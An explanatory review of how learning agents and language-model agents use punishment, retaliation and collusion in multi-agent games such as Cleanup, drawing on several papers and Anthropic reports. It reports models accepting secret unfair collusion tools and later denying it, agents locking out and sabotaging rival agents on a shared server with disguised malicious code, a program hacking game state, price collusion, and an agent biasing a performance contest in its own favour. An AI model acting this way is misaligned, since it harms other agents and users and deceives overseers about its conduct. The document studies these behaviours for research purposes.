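All six kinds of trained agent scored lower with the bots that ate first, by 14% to 32%. These lower scores don't necessarily mean that the agents misjudged the bots, because agents trained specifically for each test, which could learn the bots' schedule, also scored lower with the bots that ate first, by 42%. Timing may explain much of the gap, since bots that eat first spend the last 250 steps of the episode cleaning, when there is little time left for anyone to eat the resulting apples.

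The envy reward of Hughes and colleagues can produce something like retaliation without the victim judging the shooter. Suppose five agents have equal traces and one of them loses 50 points to a fine. The other four are then each 50 points ahead, so with an envy weight of 5, the victim loses 250 points of subjective reward per step. Fining any one of them cuts this loss to about 190. The victim has no more reason to fine the agent that shot it than to fine a bystander, and the agent it fines is then in much the same position. The fighting among Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents may have escalated this way, but this is a guess based on the formula.

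### Enforcers with different standards

Two agents can treat each other as offenders even if each punishes only what it regards as a violation. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, studies games in which several outcomes could reasonably count as cooperation and the players prefer different ones.

The main example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Bach gives them 4 and 1 points, and Stravinsky gives them 2 each. A player that wants the highest total should favour Bach, while one that wants equality should favour Stravinsky. A third standard, maximising the product of the two players' average payoffs, favours alternating between the concerts, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation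 is best by all three standards, so this disagreement doesn't arise.

The researchers trained agents with a form of tit-for-tat that learns two policies. One pursues the outcome the agent's standard recommends, and the other punishes. The agent switches to punishing when its partner departs from the standard. The table shows average points per round over 40 training runs.

| Standards of the two players | Player 1 | Player 2 |
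|---|---|---|
| Both want the highest total | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both want equality | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first two rows are for agents that trained together. Pairing agents from separate runs made little difference as long as they had the same standard. When their standards differed, both players got nothing, regardless of which player had which standard.

This is a surprising failure for agents built to cooperate, but it doesn't show how much of the damage punishment caused. A player that always chooses Bach and one that always chooses Stravinsky also get 0 each, even if neither punishes the other. Measuring the effect of punishment would require a game in which punishment harms the target beyond the failure to coordinate, as a beam does.

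Stastny and colleagues found a similar problem without giving agents a standard. They trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how its own learning affects the other's. Pairs that trained together averaged 2.69 and 1.34 points, while pairs assembled from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. Each run had settled on its own way of cooperating, and the researchers suspect that the agents punished partners that cooperated differently.

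Agents could avoid the clash by telling each other which standards they accept. In a protocol that Stastny and colleagues propose, the players pick at random from the standards they both accept, and fall back on a default policy if there are none. If both accept either standard, they can expect 3 and 1.5 points. A player that insists on its favourite while the other stays flexible does better, getting 4 instead of 3 or 2 instead of 1.5. If both insist, they get only about 1.0 and 0.3. These payoffs have the same order as those in Chicken, so each player does best to insist if it expects the other to give way.

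The same clash could easily occur with a beam in Cleanup. Suppose one enforcer expects every agent to clean a little in each 100 steps, while another expects equal cleaning over the whole episode. The first fines an agent that is halfway through a 250-step turn in the orchard. The second treats this as an attack on an agent that has done its share and fines the first, which treats that fine as an attack on an enforcer. The two come into conflict even though neither has broken its own rule and no raiders are involved. Vinitsky and colleagues' norm-learning agents avoid much of this because they learn from one public record, but two groups that had learned from different records could also clash this way when they met. No experiment described here has tested that with beams.

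### Judging by outcomes or by actions

An agent could avoid the question of motive by looking only at results. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposes agents that use only their own past rewards to decide whether to cooperate. Such an agent keeps cooperating while its rewards are as high as they should be with a cooperative partner, and defects when they fall short. It doesn't need to see what its partner did, which is useful in games where agents see only part of the map.

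The drawback is that an agent can mistake bad luck for selfishness by its partner. Suppose an agent gets an apple on 20% of steps with a cooperative partner and on 10% with a selfish one, and that it retaliates if it has eaten fewer than 15 apples in the last 100 steps. It will wrongly retaliate against a cooperative partner about 8% of the time and fail to retaliate against a selfish one about 7% of the time. Judging over 1,000 steps would make both errors very rare, but a 1,000-step episode would end before the agent could respond.

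The tit-for-tat agents in the concert game judge actions instead. They compare a partner's actions with what their own standard requires, so they aren't misled by bad luck, but they misjudge a partner who follows a different standard. Neither method is enough to tell whether a hit is punishment or an attack. An agent that looks only at its rewards reacts the same way to a 25-step time-out whether it was deserved or not. An agent that looks at actions also needs to know what the target did before the shot. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge the limits of relying on consequences and argue that agents also need to understand the intentions behind an action.

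### Punishment and revenge among people

Laboratory experiments with people provide much better evidence of retaliation, but they apply to learning agents only by analogy. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with 16 groups of participants around the world. In some places, people punished high contributors as much as low ones, and in some, punishment of high contributors was strong enough to cancel the increase in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. Revenge is one possible motive, since free riders may suspect that high contributors had punished them.

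In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let participants punish those who had punished them. They retaliated against about a quarter of the punishments they received. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than in a version without punishment.

A one-in-four chance of retaliation could turn a worthwhile fine in Cleanup into a loss. If a fine leads to 10 extra apples, shared among five agents, the shooter ends up 1 point ahead. If the target fires back a quarter of the time, the shooter also loses an average of 12.5 points, so the fine would have to lead to at least 68 extra apples for the shooter to come out ahead. But a selfish learner has less reason to retaliate than an angry person does. It loses a point by firing back and gains nothing unless the other agent then shoots less later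 in the same episode.

### Knowing who did what

If ambiguity is the problem, knowing who the others are and what they have been doing should help. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* tested this with 120 people, who played Cleanup in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in each of two conditions. In one, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the other, all the other players looked alike, and each person saw only their own bar.

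The researchers ran the same comparison with 120 learning agents. Average results per group were:

| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total points | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |

People earned 25% more when they were identifiable, and agents earned 78% more. The raw scores aren't comparable, because people played longer episodes in a more generous version of the game. Both people and agents also took turns at the river more when they could tell one another apart. Colours and records help players tell a free rider from someone who is between turns.

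The identifiable and anonymous conditions differed in both colours and bars, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising others from the effect of seeing their records. Shame may have mattered as much as better judgement. On a seven-point scale, people rated their concern about others tracking their cleaning at 4.0 when they were identifiable and 1.8 when they were anonymous.

The agents' result is weaker evidence because the researchers built in a motive that depends on the cleaning records. Each agent loses reward when it has cleaned less than the group's average, and loses a little when it has cleaned more. Noise corrupted these records in the anonymous condition, so it was likely to have some effect.

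Both people and agents could also fine one another. A person who issued a fine lost 4 points and the target lost 40, while agents had Cleanup's usual fine. The researchers didn't vary the fines, so the study doesn't show whether identities made fines more accurate or retaliation less common.

A record also has to go back far enough to distinguish agents that take turns cleaning from agents that rarely clean. The agents' measure of cleaning shrinks by 3% at every step, so an agent that has cleaned without a break and then eats for 100 steps scores almost the same as one that cleans on one step in twenty. An enforcer that relied on this measure would fine both.

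## Do agents built on language models use such actions differently?

The learning agents in the experiments described so far had to fire a beam many times to learn what it was useful for. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can read a description of the beam before its first move. It also starts with whatever it learned about fairness, punishment and theft from its training text.

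Researchers usually describe the rules and the current situation to the model in words, and it replies with an action. Its weights don't change during play. If it adapts, it's because the researchers feed its notes or a record of earlier steps back to it as text. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model may start shooting because of one sentence in its instructions, and useless shots won't make it stop unless it infers from the text it's given that shooting doesn't help.

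The wording of the instructions can also suggest a purpose for the action. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026), models play a text version of Cleanup with instructions that recommend zapping other players "for competitive edge". In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where models write programs that control the agents, the Cleanup instructions call the weapon a "penalty beam" but don't specify whom to penalise. The instructions for Guo and colleagues' orchard game list only the beam's effects.

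| Game | Cost to the shooter | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | No points | Two hits remove it for 25 steps |
| Cleanup, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* | 1 point per shot | Loses 50 points and is out for 25 steps |
| Cleanup, Zeng and Rudzicz | No points | Frozen for 5 steps |
| Orchard game, Guo and colleagues | A short wait before the next shot | Back to a starting point, inactive for 12 steps |

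When Zeng and Rudzicz asked twelve models about Cleanup, the four that companies offer through online services all described the standard research version, with some mistakes. GPT-4.1, for example, described a single zap that cleans the river in one place and can stun agents in another. The other eight reported no familiarity with the game. If a model's training data included descriptions of Cleanup, it may also have included what researchers consider good behaviour in it.

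### One program for every player

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write short programs that read the full state of the game and return an action. Each model revised its program three times, each time after ten copies of it had played together for 1,000 steps. In one condition, the model saw only its previous code and the agents' average reward. In the other, it also saw the four group measures of Perolat and colleagues: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the instructions were to maximize the reward per agent. The table shows the group's points per step.

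| Game and model | First attempt | Revised with reward only | Revised with reward and group measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The extra measures made almost no difference in Gathering, where Gemini's programs already collected about 95% of the apples that could grow. They helped in Cleanup, where a low reward can mean either that there are too few cleaners and apples stop growing, or that there are too many and cleaning loses more reward than it adds. Low sustainability is a sign of too few cleaners, and low equality is a sign of too many.

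The published samples of Gathering code differ in how they use the beam. One program, written with the group measures, assigns each agent the squares it can reach before any other agent, and its agents never fire. Another, written with reward alone, gives each agent a vertical strip of the map but also includes a combat routine. Under this routine, an agent fires whenever a shot would remove a rival, turns to line up a shot, chases wounded rivals up to eight squares away, and flees when one more hit would remove it.

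The feedback defined peace as "absence of aggressive beaming", so the model also received a hint that shooting is bad. Information about the group may therefore not be the only reason the model was peaceful. The samples come from single programs, and the main results leave out the peace scores, so it is unclear how common either style was.

It matters even more that every agent runs the same code. A shot that only moves apples from one agent to another leaves the average reward unchanged, and the steps spent aiming can only lower it. The model is in effect choosing a policy for a team, so its peaceful programs are no evidence that it would avoid shooting as one self-interested player among others.

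Punishment has no obvious use in this arrangement either. A hit from the penalty beam removes 51 points from the group's total, which lowers the average of ten agents by 5.1. A programmer who wants an idle agent to clean can write that instruction into the code. One Cleanup program has four numbered agents clean once waste passes a set level. The other six never clean, which would be free riding in a group of independent agents but is part of the plan here.

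The published Cleanup excerpts contain no shots with the penalty beam. Other programs may have fired it, but the scores don't show whether they did. In Claude's worst first attempt, the group lost 7,900 points. About 155 penalty hits would explain that loss, but so would ten agents firing the cleaning beam on four out of five steps, since each cleaning shot also subtracts a point.

The programs need access to the game's internal state to navigate, and they could also change it. In a separate test, the researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and one of its programs removed rivals without using the beam by setting their time-outs to infinity. Against nine agents that just walked to the nearest apple, this raised the attacker's score from 17 to 103. The programs in the main experiments showed no sign of such cheating.

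### An offer to gang up

Zeng and Rudzicz gave each player its own model, so players could have opposing interests. They offered some players a secret tool, either a private message channel with one partner or strategic hints that only the two of them would see. The standard offer stated that the tool was unfair to the other players. A player could refuse, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

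Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. These rates appear to come from offers made in Liar's Bar, a card game about bluffing, so they may overstate how readily the models would accept in Cleanup.

The researchers then reworded the offer but kept the same tool. The table shows acceptance of the channel, then of the hints, for the two models that had refused and one that had accepted.

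| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and openly unfair | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Neutral | 100%, 49% | 58%, 90% | 100%, 100% |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 52%, 100% |
| No "unfair" label | 0%, 0% | 0%, 86% | 100%, 100% |
| Ethical concerns added | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Ethical concerns and penalties added | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

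The neutral offer still described private access for two players, so a model could have inferred that it would disadvantage the others. Both models that refused accepted the neutral offer much more often than harmless tools with similar wording, so a general habit of accepting whatever sounds neutral cannot explain the result. Their refusals seem to have depended more on words such as "unfair" and "fight against" than on what the tool does.

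Models sometimes accepted an option even when their explanations mentioned that it was unfair. GPT-4.1 mentioned unfairness in 36 of 40 explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in 35 of 40 explanations for refusing. The goal in the instructions also affected some models' choices. When it wasn't explicitly told to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel.

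Four newer models were less uniform. Claude Sonnet 5 refused both openly unfair tools. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the unfair channel but never the unfair hints. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each accepted the channel in at most 10% of trials, and accepted the hints in 68% and 28%, respectively. All four always accepted the channel when the wording was neutral and nobody mentioned an observer.

Three of these four models sometimes denied having accepted a tool. Almost all of these denials came when the observer could see only the model's public statement. A group therefore can't rely on asking its members who did what.

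### The same number of zaps, with different victims

Only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, played Cleanup with the tools. Each game lasted 30 steps on a five-by-six grid, and a zap could hit only a player on an adjacent square. The table shows averages before and after two of the four players formed an alliance.

| | Zaps, share of actions | Cleaning, share of actions | Apples per player per game |
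|---|---|---|---|
| Allies with the channel | 65% → 65% | 3% → 4% | 6.79 → 5.87 |
| Outsiders | 26% → 2% | 31% → 1% | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Allies with the hints | 64% → 67% | 13% → 12% | 6.35 → 6.61 |
| Outsiders | 29% → 1% | 18% → 0.3% | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The allies fired about as often as before, but the outsiders almost stopped acting. The most likely explanation is that the allies stopped zapping each other and fired only at the outsiders, who then spent nearly the whole game frozen. Six well-timed hits can freeze a player for 30 steps, so freezing both outsiders for that long takes twelve. The allies fired about 39 times a game between them, and a frozen player can't move away from the next shot. Zeng and Rudzicz report how often players fired but not whom they hit, though in two illustrated games the allies never zapped each other.

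A measure of aggression that counts shots, like the one Leibo and colleagues used in Gathering, would have missed this change entirely.

The alliances did much more harm than good. Total apples fell from about 25 a game to 12 or 13. Allies with the channel averaged 5.87 apples, compared with 5.96 for the same two players in the corresponding games without a tool. Allies with the hints averaged 6.61, compared with 5.62. Zeng and Rudzicz define collusion as a change that helps the allies and hurts others, and these averages are much stronger evidence of harm to others than of benefit to the allies.

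In one of the illustrated games, allies stood next to apples for several steps and zapped approaching opponents instead of eating. An agent trained on reward would probably unlearn this habit, since it would collect fewer apples while waiting. But the language models kept receiving instructions in favor of zapping, and their weights never changed.

The idea of attacking outsiders came from the game. Players were offered the channel as a way to "fight against other players", and an invited partner had to agree to target them. So the experiment shows what happens when models accept and use a tool for joint attacks that the rules already recommend, not whether they would form such alliances unprompted. The three runs per condition and the small, fairly old models are further reasons not to generalise from the size of the effect.

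### Free riders that nobody can punish

Only one of the two games in *OpenSocialJax* lets agents attack each other. In the orchard game, any agent can zap another. The beam in the cleaning game affects only waste, so an agent can't use it to punish an idle neighbour. Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in groups of five copies. Each group played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and agents could carry written lessons from one trial to the next.

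For nearly every model, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials of the cleaning game went on. The researchers measured this with the effective number of cleaners, 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the number is 5. If one agent does 60% of the cleaning and two others do 20% each, it is about 2.3.

A fall may mean that agents are specialising rather than free riding. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both total cleaning and rewards high. Groups of GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which looks like free riding. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

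When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning while Qwen and DeepSeek almost stopped. Claude identified an agent in its notes that never cleaned, but it could respond only by continuing to clean or stopping, and it continued. It earned far less reward than it did among copies of itself, while the mixed group collected more apples than any group of identical models except Claude's.

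A group without sanctions can still have a public good if one member is willing to supply it. Guo and colleagues didn't test a penalty beam, so it is unknown whether one would have spread the work more fairly. A model that free rides might also have used the beam to remove rivals from the orchard.

Having a weapon does not ensure that agents will preserve a shared resource. In the orchard game, agents could zap one another, but every group still ate all the apples before the trial ended. Groups made up of copies of Claude Opus 5.5 kept their orchards going longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.3 to 10.2 for the other models. But from the third trial on, almost all of these Claude agents concluded that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the others would take the apples.

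Agents did use the beam. In one record from the first trial, rivals had sent a GPT-6 Sol agent back to a starting point within 40 steps. A Claude agent in a mixed group noted that zapping the worst offender "once or twice did not stop it". But Guo and colleagues don't report how often agents fired or at whom, so the agents may have failed because they zapped too rarely, chose the wrong targets, or had too weak a beam. Keeping two of five agents out of play would take a hit about every six steps, or somewhat less often if the walk back is long.

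The language-model agents also had little time to learn how a group responds to the beam, though they understood its effect from the start. They had five trials, whereas in the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, shooting helped to restore the orchard only after some 1,500 episodes.

### Locking colleagues out

On a real computer system, an agent can harm others with ordinary maintenance commands. An administrator needs commands that stop a hung program or lock a stolen account, and the same commands can stop a colleague's program or lock the colleague out.

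Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents used their powers in this way. Three copies of one Claude model were told to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes with each model.

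Agents built on every model soon assumed that other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled accounts, withdrew administrative rights and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs. Some went well beyond maintenance by disguising malicious code as another agent's work.

The models differed in how the conflicts ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended when one agent locked the others out or didn't end at all. In some other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up.

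The strongest models were more aggressive than those outcomes suggest. Mythos 5 and a related model, Mythos Preview, often locked their rivals out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that greater ability doesn't by itself make agents better at coordinating, and can let them use force sooner.

The experiment is also better evidence about mistaken motives than anything in the beam games. The agents did obstruct one another, but because of conflicting orders, not hostility. Agents that worked this out were often able to apologise, remove their malicious code and ask a human to decide. Still, the server could run only one final version, so the agents had a reason to fight even if they understood one another perfectly. Telling some groups about the conflicting orders at the start would show how much of the sabotage came from the misunderstanding.

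Agents can also damage a shared system with requests that are harmless one at a time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Many of them checked the queue about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. This resembles the collapse of an overharvested orchard more than agents shooting at each other, since no agent needed to target another.

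Designers can't delete the maintenance commands as they can a beam, because the agents need them for their work. They could limit each agent's commands to its own programs and accounts. Like walls in an orchard, these limits would separate the agents without removing the commands, but agents that must change the same program could still fight over it.

### Should agents be able to punish at all?

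*Back-fire Risks*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's course on cooperation among AI systems, applies the idea of dual use to abilities rather than single actions. An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Understanding what others believe makes it easier to cooperate with them, but also to deceive them. An agent that can punish may protect a norm or extort other agents. The course extends the point to essentially every ability to influence what others learn, believe or do.

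It argues that such abilities are still worth building because norms depend on sanctions, which some agent must be able to impose. That is partly true by definition, so the practical question is how often groups need norms backed by sanctions. Hughes and colleagues' guilty agents kept a river clean without relying on fines, and a single program can assign the cleaning in advance. But guilt worked only when enough of the group had it, and no single programmer will control all the agents that meet on a shared system. The case for sanctions is therefore strongest in groups of strangers with different owners.

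They are also where a badly aimed sanction is hardest to prevent. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others. It therefore recommends differential technology development, which means trying to develop protective technologies early and delaying those that add risk. Its example is when seat belts arrive relative to fast cars. It admits that nobody yet knows clearly what this would involve for cooperative AI, and advises researchers to consider the risks whenever they choose or publish a project.

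One plausible approach to punishment is to build reliable records of what agents did, limits on penalties and ways to reverse penalties before making agents better at imposing them. This would have helped on Anthropic's server, where agents could easily lock one another out but had no agreed way to settle whose orders should prevail. It would help less against a group that agrees to exploit everyone else. According to the course, no clear technical line separates cooperation from collusion. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, competing sellers colluded even without a private channel by matching one another's public prices to the penny.

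Even a peaceful settlement can involve dual-use abilities. In several of the server episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents abandoned the work their users had requested.
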